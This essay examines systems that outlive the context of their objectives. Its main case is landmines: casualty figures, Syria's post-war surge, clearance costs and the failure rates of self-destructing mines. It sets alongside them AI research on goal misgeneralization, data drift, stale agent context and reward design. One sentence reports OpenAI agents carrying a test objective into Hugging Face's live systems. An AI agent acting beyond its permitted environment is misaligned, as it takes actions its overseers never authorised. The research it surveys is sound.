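# When deployed systems outlive the context their objectives were set for

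## How an objective goes stale

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on or disturbs it, so it needs no operator once a soldier has laid it. The Dayton Peace Agreement of 21 November 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but the mines stayed in the ground, as the mine-action organisation ITF recounts in *30 Years After Dayton*. On 30 August 2025 one of them killed Mehmed Hasanamidzic, aged 19, in the village of Hodzici near the town of Doboj. He had gone into a marked minefield to bring back stray goats, according to the police account in N1's *Tragedy in Bosnia* (2025). He was born after the war ended, and *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, an article by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says the same of a whole generation now at risk. Worldwide, casualties from mines and unexploded munitions reached a five-year high that year, according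 to ABC News's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The mine had no fault. It worked as its makers intended, thirty years after the reason for laying it had gone.

Any machine or program that runs for a long time without supervision can keep pursuing an objective after the conditions it suited have changed. The *context* of an objective is the set of facts about the world, the users and the owner's purpose that made the objective sensible when someone set it. A *stale objective* is one that a system still pursues after that context has gone. *Temporal drift*, a narrower idea from machine learning, is change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer.

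"Objective" has a loose meaning here because it must cover very different systems. A mine has only a trigger, which carries out the purpose of whoever laid it. A prediction model has a quantity to estimate. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools or software to pursue a goal over many steps, usually has an instruction in ordinary language.

### Outdated purposes, outdated patterns, outdated facts

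When an old system does harm, any of several different things may be out of date, and fixing one does not fix the others.

The mine still works, but its purpose is out of date. Machine-learning researchers have found a similar problem in trained programs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs by trial and error to play a simple video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which a program dies or gets stuck. They argue that incompetence causes accidents, but a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily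 bad results. The mine fits that warning well enough, because a more reliable mine is more dangerous once the war is over.

Unlike a system with a stale objective, the game-playing program had learned the wrong goal from the start, and moving the coin only exposed the mistake. A stale objective may have been exactly right on the day someone set it. Better training would have helped the program, which went for the coin far more often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. But no amount of care in 1994 would have kept a mine's purpose valid in 2025.

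By contrast, people still want what an ageing prediction model was built to supply, but its answers have become worse. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013, to study models that classify a person's sex from a portrait. The task stayed the same, but hairstyles, clothes and accessories changed over the century, and a model trained on the older portraits lost accuracy on later ones.

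Two kinds of change can produce this effect. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs X to a model, while P(Y|X), the chance that each answer Y is right for a given input, stays fixed. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different right answer.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. The model is wrong about 5% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, because its training data included few young people. When 20% of applicants are young, the overall error rate is 8%. If that share rises to 60%, the error rate rises to 14%, even though applicants of each age are as likely to repay as before. This change in the mix of applicants is called covariate shift. Concept drift occurs when the relationship between applicants' characteristics and repayment changes. For example, after a large local employer closes, applicants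 with a certain job and income might repay 80% of the time instead of 95%, even if the mix of applicants stays the same. The model would keep approving them at the old rate, and a check that looked only at incoming applications would miss the change.

Usage of the term "concept drift" varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including covariate shift. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from incremental drift, which adds a slight change at every step, and from recurrent drift, in which an old pattern returns, as with the seasons. A model that fits badly in January may fit again in July, so a poor month does not prove that its context is gone permanently.

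An AI agent with the right purpose and enough skill can still fail because it acts on a fact that is no longer true. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had an agent manage the files of an online shop. The agent read a file in which orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent's involvement. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said the order did not qualify. Liu and colleagues call an observation stale at a given step if it is still in the text the agent works from but no longer matches what a fresh reading of the same source would return. (They call that text "context", a narrower sense than the one defined above.) The change in their example was an explicit edit to a file, but changes in a person's life often go unannounced. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user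 who once mentioned living in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities in Portland.

One way to classify a doubtful case is to ask what would fix it. The shipping agent needs to read the file again. The lender's model needs recent data and retraining. Neither remedy would help with the mine, because someone has to end its objective. By this test, AI agents can also fail the way the mine does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, study intent drift, in which parts of a request that the user has since replaced or withdrawn still influence the agent's final answer or action. The agent's purpose is then out of date, even if its view of the world is current.

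By contrast, the OpenAI agents that carried a test objective into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 were pursuing it in the wrong place, not for too long. Scientific American describes the incident in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

### A stated objective as dated evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises the idea of a system that treats its own objective as suited to some conditions and perhaps not others. The robot in the paper plans its movements to maximise a *reward function*, a rule that scores each course of action. A designer writes the rule with certain surroundings in mind, but robots usually treat it as the definition of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should instead treat the rule as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it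 in light of the surroundings the designer was thinking of.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum. The robot counts the features of a route (so many cells of grass, so many of dirt), multiplies each count by a weight and adds up. Let s be the weights the designer stated, w a candidate for the weights the designer truly holds, and M the environment the designer had in mind. Let φ(s, M) be the average feature counts that result when a robot follows s in M. The first assumption is about how designers behave:

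P(s | w, M) ∝ exp( β · w·φ(s, M) )

In words, a designer whose true weights are w is more likely to write down s the better the resulting behaviour in M scores by w. The number β stands for the designer's skill. At zero, the stated reward carries no information, and the higher β is, the more closely the robot should trust it. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w·φ(s, M) ) / Z(w)

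The probability that the designer truly wants w depends on how plausible w was beforehand, P(w), and on how well the stated reward serves w in the intended environment. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over all the rewards the designer might have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps a candidate from seeming likely merely because it scores every behaviour highly.

In the worked example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and it never occurs to her that the robot might come across lava. The robot then has to work on a map that is 5% lava.

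Seeing Alice's reward doesn't change what the robot believes about lava. M contains no lava, so the lava count in φ(s, M) is zero whichever reward she writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and drops out. A reward that heavily punishes lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it.

In one of their experiments, the stated reward gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for each cell of dirt and −0.2 for each cell of grass. In a simplified hypothetical where those three weights are right, a robot can take either of two routes of equal length. One crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava before the target, and the other crosses three of dirt and two of grass. A robot that takes Alice literally gives lava a weight of zero, so it scores the lava route at 1.4 and the grass route at 0.9, and drives into the lava. If the lava weight could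 be anything from −1 to +1, the lava route would score 0.4 at worst, while the grass route would still score 0.9. A robot that picks the route with the better worst case would therefore take the grass route.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. The range from −1 to +1 averages zero, so a robot that maximises its average score ends up back at 1.4 and the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point, and so they combine the inference with cautious planning. In their simulations, the combination kept the robot out of the lava more often than a literal reading did. It still helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell, though all the methods did markedly worse when a classifier first forced every cell into one of the familiar terrain types.

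These were small grid worlds with simple rewards, and the experiments did not measure what the robot lost by being cautious. It would also have avoided the unfamiliar cell if the cell had held a large reward. The underlying difficulty remains in robotics. *GIFT* (2026) describes a robot that people teach to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when its teachers meant it to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage.

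M is the useful part of the formula for systems that outlive their context, because it shows that an objective can be interpreted properly only alongside a record of the conditions its author had in mind. Many deployed systems keep the objective but not the record. A mine is the extreme case, since its trigger implements the rule but nothing in the device represents the battlefield for which the rule made sense.

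The formula assumes that the true weights w stay fixed while the surroundings change, but a peace agreement changes what people want as well as where they walk. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose a woman in poor health tells an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and some time afterwards asks it to disregard that and order her a burger. Optimising her original preferences respects the earlier instruction, but it can also give a system reason to hold a person to wishes she has outgrown, an effect they call reward lock-in. Optimising her later preferences can reward the assistant for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to settle whether the earlier or later person's wishes should count, and found that each either encouraged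 unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. The rule "follow the owner's current purpose" is therefore morally simpler for a mine, which cannot influence its owner, than for a system that can.

### Counting the harm

How much damage a stale objective does depends on fairly mundane quantities. A simple model multiplies three of them:

expected harm per year = devices still active × encounters per device per year × harm per encounter

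In an invented example, each of 10,000 mines has a 0.1% chance per year of being encountered by someone. That makes about ten encounters a year, or about 100 in ten years. If 99% of the mines expire at the start, 100 remain, and the ten-year total falls to about one. If half of all encounters are fatal, expected deaths over the ten years fall from about 50 to about 0.5.

The number of people harmed depends heavily on when the mines expire and how reliably they do so. If the same 99% expire only after five years, about 50 people will already have encountered a mine. If 90% expire at the start instead of 99%, there will be ten encounters rather than one. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from mines whose expiry mechanism failed, so a small difference in reliability can mean a tenfold difference in casualties.

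| Practice | Term it changes | Invented example | Encounters in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,000 mines stay active | about 100 |
| Design | Devices still active | 99% expire at the start | about 1 |
| Monitoring | Encounters per device | Surveys find the mines, and signs halve the encounters | about 50 |
| Decommissioning | Devices still active | Clearance teams remove 90% after five years | about 55 |

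The table simplifies what happens in practice. Design can also reduce the harm per encounter, for example with a smaller charge or, in software, narrower permissions. Monitoring changes none of the terms until somebody acts on what it finds. The minefield in Hodzici had signs, but the goats still went in. Decommissioning can raise the encounter rate while it lowers the number of devices. According to N1, the dead man's father, who had lost a leg to a mine, told reporters about ten years ago that he had dug up and disarmed nearly a hundred others himself. The model also assumes that the encounter rate is steady, but it rises when families return to a village and start to farm.

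The same arithmetic applies to software, but the proportions are very different. A minefield has many devices that people rarely encounter, and each encounter does terrible harm. A lender may run a single model that handles 50,000 applications a year. If drift adds a wrong answer in 2% of them, that is 1,000 extra errors a year, most of them minor. The balance of remedies also changes, because the arithmetic includes harm but not benefit. Nobody loses anything when a mine expires after a peace agreement, but retiring a lender's model removes all the answers that were still right along with the 1,000 new errors. That is a reason to check such a model often and retrain it before deciding to switch it off.

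## Landmines after the fighting ends

When a person steps on a pressure mine, their weight pushes down a plate, which releases a spring-loaded pin. The pin strikes a small, very sensitive detonator, which sets off the main charge. Other mines sit on a stake above the ground and throw out metal fragments when somebody pulls a tripwire. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), monitors in Syria have documented both the Russian-made PMN-2, a pressure mine, and the POMZ, a tripwire mine. Many other mines in Syria are home-made, with local names based on how people built them: the ruler, the rosary and the stone. Specialists call all these weapons *victim-activated* because the person they hurt is the one who sets them off.

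A pressure-activated landmine cannot detect a ceasefire. Its trigger responds to force, and a farmer's foot presses about as hard as a soldier's. The mine cannot receive an order to stop, and it has no clock unless its makers added a self-destruct timer. New data can fix a lender's model but would not help a mine, because the pressure on its plate does not show who is standing there or whether the war is still on.

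Landmines do not reliably stop working with age. TNT in a sealed plastic case can stay usable for decades. Rusted springs and pins, leaking seals and broken tripwires disable some mines, but nobody can tell which ones from the edge of a field. Even if one in twenty of the remaining working mines failed each year, about a fifth would still work after thirty years. The mine at Hodzici had probably been in the ground for at least that long, and Mine Action Review notes that Syria still has mined areas from its wars with Israel since 1948. Water can also expose buried mines or move them away from the locations shown on maps and warning signs. In the Kurdistan region of Iraq, text messages warn people when seasonal rain may have unearthed explosives, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

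### What the 2025 figure counts

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, publishes the main worldwide count of casualties each autumn. Its latest edition, published on 24 November 2026, records at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. That is 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a clearance charity. It is also the highest total since 2020, when there were 7,093 casualties.

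Of the 6,929 casualties in 2025, 1,955 died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The fate of the other 44 was presumably not recorded. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was known. Ages are often missing, so summaries that say children were "half of all victims" go too far. In 2024 the campaign had no age group for 2,208 of the 6,279 casualties it recorded. Myanmar had the most casualties in 2025, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602, and together they accounted for half the world total.

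The count combines two kinds of weapon that fail in different ways: mines and *explosive remnants of war*, which are other munitions that fighting leaves behind, either abandoned or unexploded. An unexploded shell, or *dud*, should have gone off when it landed. Unlike a mine that outlasts its war, a dud is a failure of capability that a better fuze would have prevented.

For 2024, the campaign's figures allow a split by device:

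| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made antipersonnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Antivehicle mines | 157 | 3% |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% |
| Cluster munition remnants | 58 | 1% |
| Other explosive remnants of war | 1,431 | 23% |
| Unidentified item | 255 | 4% |

Mines of all types therefore caused 72% of the casualties, and failed or abandoned munitions caused about a quarter. The proportions are very different for children, who made up 75% of the people of known age harmed by explosive remnants. *Syria UXO causing death, injury every six hours* (al-Mounes, 2026) reports one such case from the Damascus countryside. Malakeh Barbour's children went out last winter to gather plastic and other scraps to burn for heat, and brought home an object left over from the war without recognising it. It exploded in the heater,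 killing Ahmed, aged 17, and injuring two of his brothers. Self-destruct timers on mines would not have prevented this explosion.

### Wars that are over and wars that are not

The worldwide total also mixes old battlefields with current ones. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it are still laying mines. ABC News quotes Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-authored the 2026 count, as saying that almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. Many of those mines still do what the people who laid them want, so their objective is not out of date, though their use may be an atrocity. Moser-Puangsuwan calls Syria, by contrast, "a post-war crisis".

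No published figure separates the two, but a rough sort by country is possible using the final numbers for Myanmar and Syria and the June 2026 figures for the rest from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). That report comes from the campaign's own research arm.

| Countries | Casualties in 2025 | Share of 6,929 |
|---|---|---|
| Syria and Afghanistan, where the main war has ended | 2,099 | 30% |
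| Myanmar, Palestine, Nigeria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Colombia, where fighting went on or had no settled end | 3,253 | 47% |
| Everywhere else, plus later additions to the preliminary figures | 1,577 | 23% |

About 30% of the casualties occurred in two countries whose main wars are over. The last row might raise that share considerably, since it includes countries such as Bosnia, Cambodia, Laos and Angola, but it also includes Mali and Burkina Faso, where armed groups are now laying improvised mines.

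Grouping casualties by country is a crude way to tell whether a mine had outlived its purpose. A minefield loses its purpose when the front moves on, which may be years before a peace agreement. In the Mykolaiv region of Ukraine, farmers have returned to contaminated land while the war continues elsewhere, and an accident there is counted in the second row of the table. The first row has the opposite problem, because some of Syria's 2025 casualties came from munitions that spread only after the government fell. A proper answer would require knowing when each device was laid and when fighting stopped at that spot. Casualty records seldom include those dates. For 2024, they lack even the type of mine or munition for 1,016 people, or 16% of the total.

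Between 2024 and 2025 the world total rose by 650, and Syria's rose by 587. Without Syria, the total would have risen from 5,264 to 5,327, or about 1%. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the record partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is fair for the total, which new mines in Myanmar and elsewhere keep high, but the increase that made 2025 the worst year since 2020 came almost entirely from Syria, where the war had just ended.

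### Syria after December 2024

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell on 8 December 2024, after more than 13 years of war. Recorded casualties in Syria had risen from 834 in 2022 to 933 in 2023 and 1,015 in 2024. In 2025 they rose by 58% to 1,602, a figure that was the same in the preliminary and final counts.

The obvious explanation is that people went home. About 1.3 million Syrians came back from abroad in 2025, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines*. More than 3 million had returned by December if people displaced within the country are included, according to *Working alongside national partners in Syria*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). In the harm model of the previous section, this raises the number of encounters per device. The risk is worst along old front lines, which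 held many mines and few civilians during the war and then became farmland again. About a quarter of the accidents in the first months happened in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, where people were turning former front lines into fields. Simon Jackson of the HALO Trust, a clearance charity, told al-Mounes that more than 60% of incidents in Syria have taken place on agricultural or grazing land.

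But the number of devices within reach also rose. Soldiers abandoned vehicles and weapons stores, and military strikes on ammunition depots scattered their contents. Mine Action Review lists both among the causes, along with poverty, which drives people to collect scrap metal, and the lack of a working clearance service, which leads civilians to try to dismantle explosives themselves. Old mines therefore don't account for all of the rise.

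Better recording may also explain the rise in reported casualties. Before December 2024, three separate systems coordinated mine action in Syria's government-held areas, north-west and north-east. In 2024 Norwegian People's Aid found unrecorded mined areas, but the Assad authorities would not let it record them because they lay around military sites. Syria Mine Action AoR, the UN-led group that coordinates the work, wrote in *Increasing casualty numbers raise concern over the extent of explosive ordnance contamination* (2025) that freedom to travel also "brought to light" the scale of the contamination. More travel leads to more accidents and also puts more people in a position to report them.

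Nobody knows what share of casualties is recorded, but invented percentages can illustrate how much recording would have had to improve to explain the whole jump. If recorders caught half of all casualties in 2024 and 60% in 2025, the true total would have risen from 2,030 to 2,670, or by 32% instead of 58%. For better recording to explain the entire increase, the share caught would have had to rise from 50% to 79% in a single year.

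The monthly pace offers better evidence. Several organisations have published counts for different stretches of time, and dividing each by its length gives this:

| Period | Recorded casualties | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 933 | 78 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 1,006 | about 170 |
| June to early December 2025 | about 600 | about 100 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 298 (civilians only) | about 100 |
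| January to August 2026 | almost 700 | just under 90 |

The second row comes from UN and Red Cross figures in Mine Action Review. For the third, MAG's *One year on from the fall of Assad* (2025) gives 1,612 casualties for the year to 3 December 2025, based on data from the safety organisation INSO, and subtracting the 1,006 leaves about 600. The fourth row comes from Syria Mine Action AoR (2026) and the last from Jackson. Small differences between rows mean little because the compilers and their rules differ.

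The pace roughly doubled and then fell most of the way back. A rush of people into unfamiliar or long-abandoned places would produce that pattern, and Jackson describes "a large spike in accidents as people rushed back to their communities". Better recording would not explain the fall, because a new reporting network does not normally disappear after six months. The surge also came very early. By the end of February 2025 the UN's humanitarian office had counted 463 casualties since the start of December, while regular country-wide coordination meetings began only on 6 February and the government did not put a minister in charge of mine action until March. Most of the rise was therefore probably real, though the share due to better recording can't be reliably estimated.

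(The casualty "every six hours" in the title of al-Mounes's article fits the whole period since the fall of Assad, with its total of at least 2,375. The 2026 figure works out at about one every eight hours.)

Even the improved records are incomplete. In MAG's figures, 37% of Syria's casualties died, compared with 28% worldwide. Syria's explosives may be deadlier or its hospitals worse, but the share of deaths would also be high if many light injuries went unrecorded. The recorders also disagree on the number of deaths. INSO counted 590 in the first year. ARK News' *Nearly 4,000 Civilians Killed in Syria by Explosive Remnants of War* (2026) reports that the Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026), a group whose field researchers have tracked the conflict since 2011, counted only 329 civilians killed by April 2026.

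The network's series has the advantage of covering fifteen years, all compiled by one organisation. It records 3,799 civilian deaths from mines and cluster munition remnants between March 2011 and April 2026. Of these, 3,470 occurred during the 165 months of war and 329 after the fall of Assad, which is about 21 a month in both periods. By this measure, the end of the war has so far not reduced the rate at which these weapons kill civilians.

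In other countries, too, changes in recording can affect casualty figures more than changes in events do. Myanmar's preliminary 2025 figure was 745 because only one source had reported by June. Five months later, with more sources, it was 1,891. For Nigeria, the Monitor's preliminary figure was 296, while the government reported 577. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions, since a third of the incidents behind the government's figure were air strikes and artillery fire. Even counts that nearly agree may be incomplete. In Ukraine in 2024, the campaign counted 293 casualties and the UN human rights office 283, and the campaign takes the match as a sign that both are missing the same people.

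### Fences, and people who cannot stay out

Live mines can remain in the ground without hurting anyone if people are able to avoid them. On the Falkland Islands, minefields from the 1982 war between Argentina and Britain stayed behind fences and warning signs for 38 years and are not known to have killed or injured any civilians. In the harm model, the number of active devices hardly changed, but encounters per device stayed close to zero.

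The islands had unusual advantages. Only a few thousand people lived there, most of them in one town, and the sheep farmers had enough other land to do without the fenced parts. Few places are like that, as the death at Hodzici showed. *Landmine Monitor 2025* reports that people often enter areas they know may be mined because they have no other land to farm or no safer way to school. A fence marks the danger but doesn't provide other land or a safer route. Someone also has to repair it for decades, and a post-war government with no money is unlikely to do so.

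Education has similar limits, although it is cheap and can start at once. In Syria, aid workers have printed warnings on bread packaging at bakeries that displaced families use. Five countries, including Afghanistan and Cambodia, now record whether accident victims had received safety lessons, which should eventually show whether the lessons change what people do. The campaign has not yet reported a result.

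Cambodia is the best-known example of a long-term decline in casualties. In the mid-1990s, while the government was still fighting the Khmer Rouge, mines and other munitions killed or injured thousands of people there every year. Cambodia was not on the campaign's lists of countries with more than 100 casualties in 2024 or 2025. Clearance explains part of the decline, since Cambodia has for years cleared more land than almost any other country. But the fighting also stopped, so nobody was replacing the mines, and a generation of villagers learned which places to avoid. It is impossible to tell from the casualty totals alone how much each of these causes contributed. Casualties have also fallen in Afghanistan, but not as far. Its war ended in 2021, and it still had 624 casualties in 2024 and 497 in the preliminary count for 2025.

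### Clearance as late decommissioning

Removing a minefield means decommissioning thousands of devices that were not designed to be removed, usually without help from the people who laid them. In a *non-technical survey*, staff interview residents, study old records and accident reports, and look at the land from outside to decide where mines might be. In a *technical survey*, they enter with detectors, machines or trained animals to find the edges of the mined area. During *clearance*, the slow part, a team searches every square metre to a set depth and destroys what it finds. The authorities then *release* the land, declaring it safe to use.

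Farmers lose the use of land suspected of being mined, even if it contains no mines. Countries in the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,115 square kilometres of land in 2024, 80% of it through non-technical survey, which involves no digging. People had kept off, or had been told to keep off, nearly 900 square kilometres where a closer look found no good evidence of mines.

MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts clearance in 2025 at 162.88 square kilometres and 115,453 antipersonnel mines. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the area. The area fell by 7% and the number of mines by 12% from 2024, when the totals were 175.39 square kilometres and 131,190 mines, according to MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). MAG's area figures come from Mine Action Review. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports more than twice as much land cleared in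 2025, 388.3 square kilometres across 22 treaty members. The two bodies must be counting different things as mined land or as clearance, but they agree that the total fell.

International donors spent $571 million on clearance programmes in 2024, or about $3.30 for each square metre cleared and $4,400 for each antipersonnel mine destroyed. Including the full $306 million that affected countries spent on their own mine programmes raises those figures to about $5 and $6,700. Neither set of figures is a true unit cost, because the money also paid for surveys, safety lessons and the disposal of shells and bombs, and a steep jungle hillside costs far more to search than a flat field. Still, finding a mine costs thousands of dollars, and almost all of that is spent searching ground that has no mine in it.

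Losing a minefield's records makes clearing it much more expensive. A good record gives a fixed reference point, the position of each row, and the number and type of mines. In an invented example, soldiers laid 100 mines in a strip 1,000 metres long and 10 metres wide. With the record, a team searches 10,000 square metres. At $4 a square metre, that costs $40,000, or $400 a mine. Without it, residents may know only that the mines are somewhere in a belt 500 metres wide. The team then has to search 500,000 square metres, which costs $2 million, or $20,000 a mine. A survey would shrink the belt, but it takes time and depends on people's memories.

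A team can also use the record to decide when to stop searching. If the record lists 100 mines and the team has found 97, three are missing or have already exploded. Without a record, the team couldn't tell whether those 97 were all of them.

Syria's clearance figures resemble those of a country without minefield records. In 2024, teams there cleared 3.61 square kilometres of mined land and destroyed 84 antipersonnel mines, or one for every 43,000 square metres. The worldwide average that year was one for every 1,300. Lost maps are only part of the reason. Armed groups also scattered improvised mines through houses and rubble instead of laying them in rows, and much of the land contained other munitions. But a source in the defence ministry's engineering units told al-Mounes that missing minefield maps were one of the main difficulties. The government, its ally Hezbollah, opposition groups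 and Islamic State all laid mines or booby-traps, and forces that have collapsed can't hand over their records. The ministry has no accurate estimate of the total contaminated area and hears of new sites every day.

In the Damascus suburb of Jobar, HALO's teams needed about eight months to clear some 200,000 square metres of roads because every piece of scrap metal in the rubble can set off a detector. Jackson expects clearing the whole country to take 20 to 30 years, and at least ten even if everyone worked twice as fast. The work is also dangerous, and mines and other ordnance have killed 47 Syrian soldiers and injured more than 90 since the new authorities took power. Effort rose sharply in 2025, when mine-action organisations in Syria surveyed more than 2,900 square kilometres and destroyed more than 27,000 explosive items, according to the Syria Mine Action AoR. The main weakness is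 funding, since in 2024 the sector received 13% of the $51 million it had asked for.

A country can finish clearing its known mines. Croatia declared itself free of them in 2026, after almost 30 years of clearance, although it had still recorded casualties in 2025. Undiscovered mines may remain after clearance ends. Algeria reported the end of its clearance in December 2016 but still teaches people in some areas how to avoid anything its teams may have missed, and Nicaragua's army has kept staff ready to respond when someone reports another find.

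## Mines built to destroy themselves

Unlike a simple pressure mine, a self-destructing mine has a timer set to destroy it after a fixed period. This is a form of *expiry*, meaning any built-in end to a system's activity that needs no action by its owner. Nobody has to return to the minefield or even remember that it exists. American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and clearance workers later found many more of them intact than the official failure rate implied. Most of the evidence comes from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

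### From launch to flat battery

Soldiers lay ordinary mines by hand, but aircraft, artillery shells and other dispensers throw *scatterable* mines across the ground, dozens or hundreds at a time. In 1991, US forces most often used the Gator, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The Air Force version of the bomb holds 72 antitank and 22 antipersonnel mines, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026). The antipersonnel mines deter enemy soldiers from disarming the antitank mines.

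GAO quotes a 1998 Army field manual on how such a mine works. To arm, the mine must receive two signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as the spin of a shell or a sudden acceleration, and the other is electronic. Because it needs both, a knock in a warehouse is unlikely to arm it. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct timer. A short countdown then gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or crew time to leave. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up immediately.

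The rest stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. Most systems have three settings: 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. The mines explode after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a 4-hour minefield starts to destroy itself after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and a 15-day minefield after 12 days.

If the timer fails, the battery is the backup. Unlike a simple pressure mine, a scatterable mine of this kind needs electric current to detect a target and fire. Its battery runs down within 90 to 120 days, after which the mine should no longer work. This *self-deactivation* is a sensible backup because nothing has to work at the right moment. But a mine whose 4-hour timer fails could stay active for 120 days, 720 times as long as the commander intended.

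Even a mine with a perfect timer can outlast its purpose. A commander who expects an attack may set the mines to last 15 days, but if the front moves on after two, they will still block that ground for at least ten more. Self-destruction doesn't prevent the mines' objective from becoming outdated, but it does limit how long they stay active afterward.

### Twelve expected, 1,977 found

The Defense Department told GAO that the self-destruct mechanism works 99.99% of the time. At that rate, the 117,634 mines the services reported using should have left about 12 duds.

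After the war, the government of Kuwait hired contractors to clear the battlefield in seven sectors. One sector, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase, went to an American company called Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS). It employed more than 500 people there, including about 150 retired US military bomb-disposal experts. In that one sector, CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves.

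The contractor's count of duds in the CMS sector equals 1.7% of all the mines used in the war. If the count is right, the true failure rate was probably higher, because GAO could get no figures for the other six sectors or for Iraq. If a quarter of the mines had fallen in the CMS sector, for example, the failure rate there would have been 6.7%. The Army's field manual said that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, which implies roughly 2,400 to 5,900 duds from the whole war, so the contractor's count is unremarkable by that standard.

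The next table divides the count by type. ADAM is an artillery-fired antipersonnel mine, and RAAM is its antitank equivalent. Only the totals for Gators and for all mines come directly from the services. The split between the two kinds of Gator assumes that every bomb had the Air Force mix, and the ADAM figure is what remains after subtracting the other types.

| Type | Used in the war | Duds found by CMS | Duds as share of mines used |
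|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | about 89,400 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, antipersonnel | about 27,300 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| ADAM | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM row must contain an error, because it lists 746 duds from 432 mines. The Department of Defense used this as its main example when it objected to GAO's draft. It argued in its letter that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded munitions and so made American mines look less reliable than they were.

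The ADAM figure is suspicious too, because it would mean that at least 43% of those mines failed. CMS may have misidentified some of what it found, or American artillery may have fired more mines than the services recorded. The Army told GAO that it knew of no confirmed use of its mines in the war, but that its archives might contain evidence it hadn't found. GAO did not resolve the inconsistency.

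But artillery fired fewer than 1% of the recorded mines. Excluding both artillery types still leaves 1,046 Gator duds, compared with about 12 expected at the official rate. Even if CMS had wrongly identified nine out of ten of those, the remaining 105 would be about nine times the expected number. Unrecorded use can't explain the number of duds either. At the official rate of 0.01%, it would take almost 20 million mines to produce 1,977 duds. The entire American stockpile in 1990 was about 19 million, and US forces took only about 2 million self-destructing mines to the region.

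The ratio of Gator duds is also odd. A Gator bomb holds more than three antitank mines for each antipersonnel mine, but CMS reported four antipersonnel duds for each antitank dud. The antipersonnel mines may have failed far more often, or workers may have confused the two types, which would not change the total number of Gator duds.

There are also good reasons to take the count seriously. The Defense Department's project manager for mines visited the operation and thought its methods, training and records were thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS by the area cleared, so the company had no financial reason to inflate the number of items. The department never offered a rival count, and it used the same CMS data when it assessed for Congress whether to fit better fuzes to other munitions. The exact number of duds is unreliable, but the share of mines left lying in Kuwait can't have been 0.01%.

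### Why the proving ground gave a different answer

GAO notes that the official rates came from proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years. Those tests left no live mines behind, which is strong evidence that the mines rarely stay live under test conditions. If more than about one mine in 22,000 typically stayed live under those conditions, the tests would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none.

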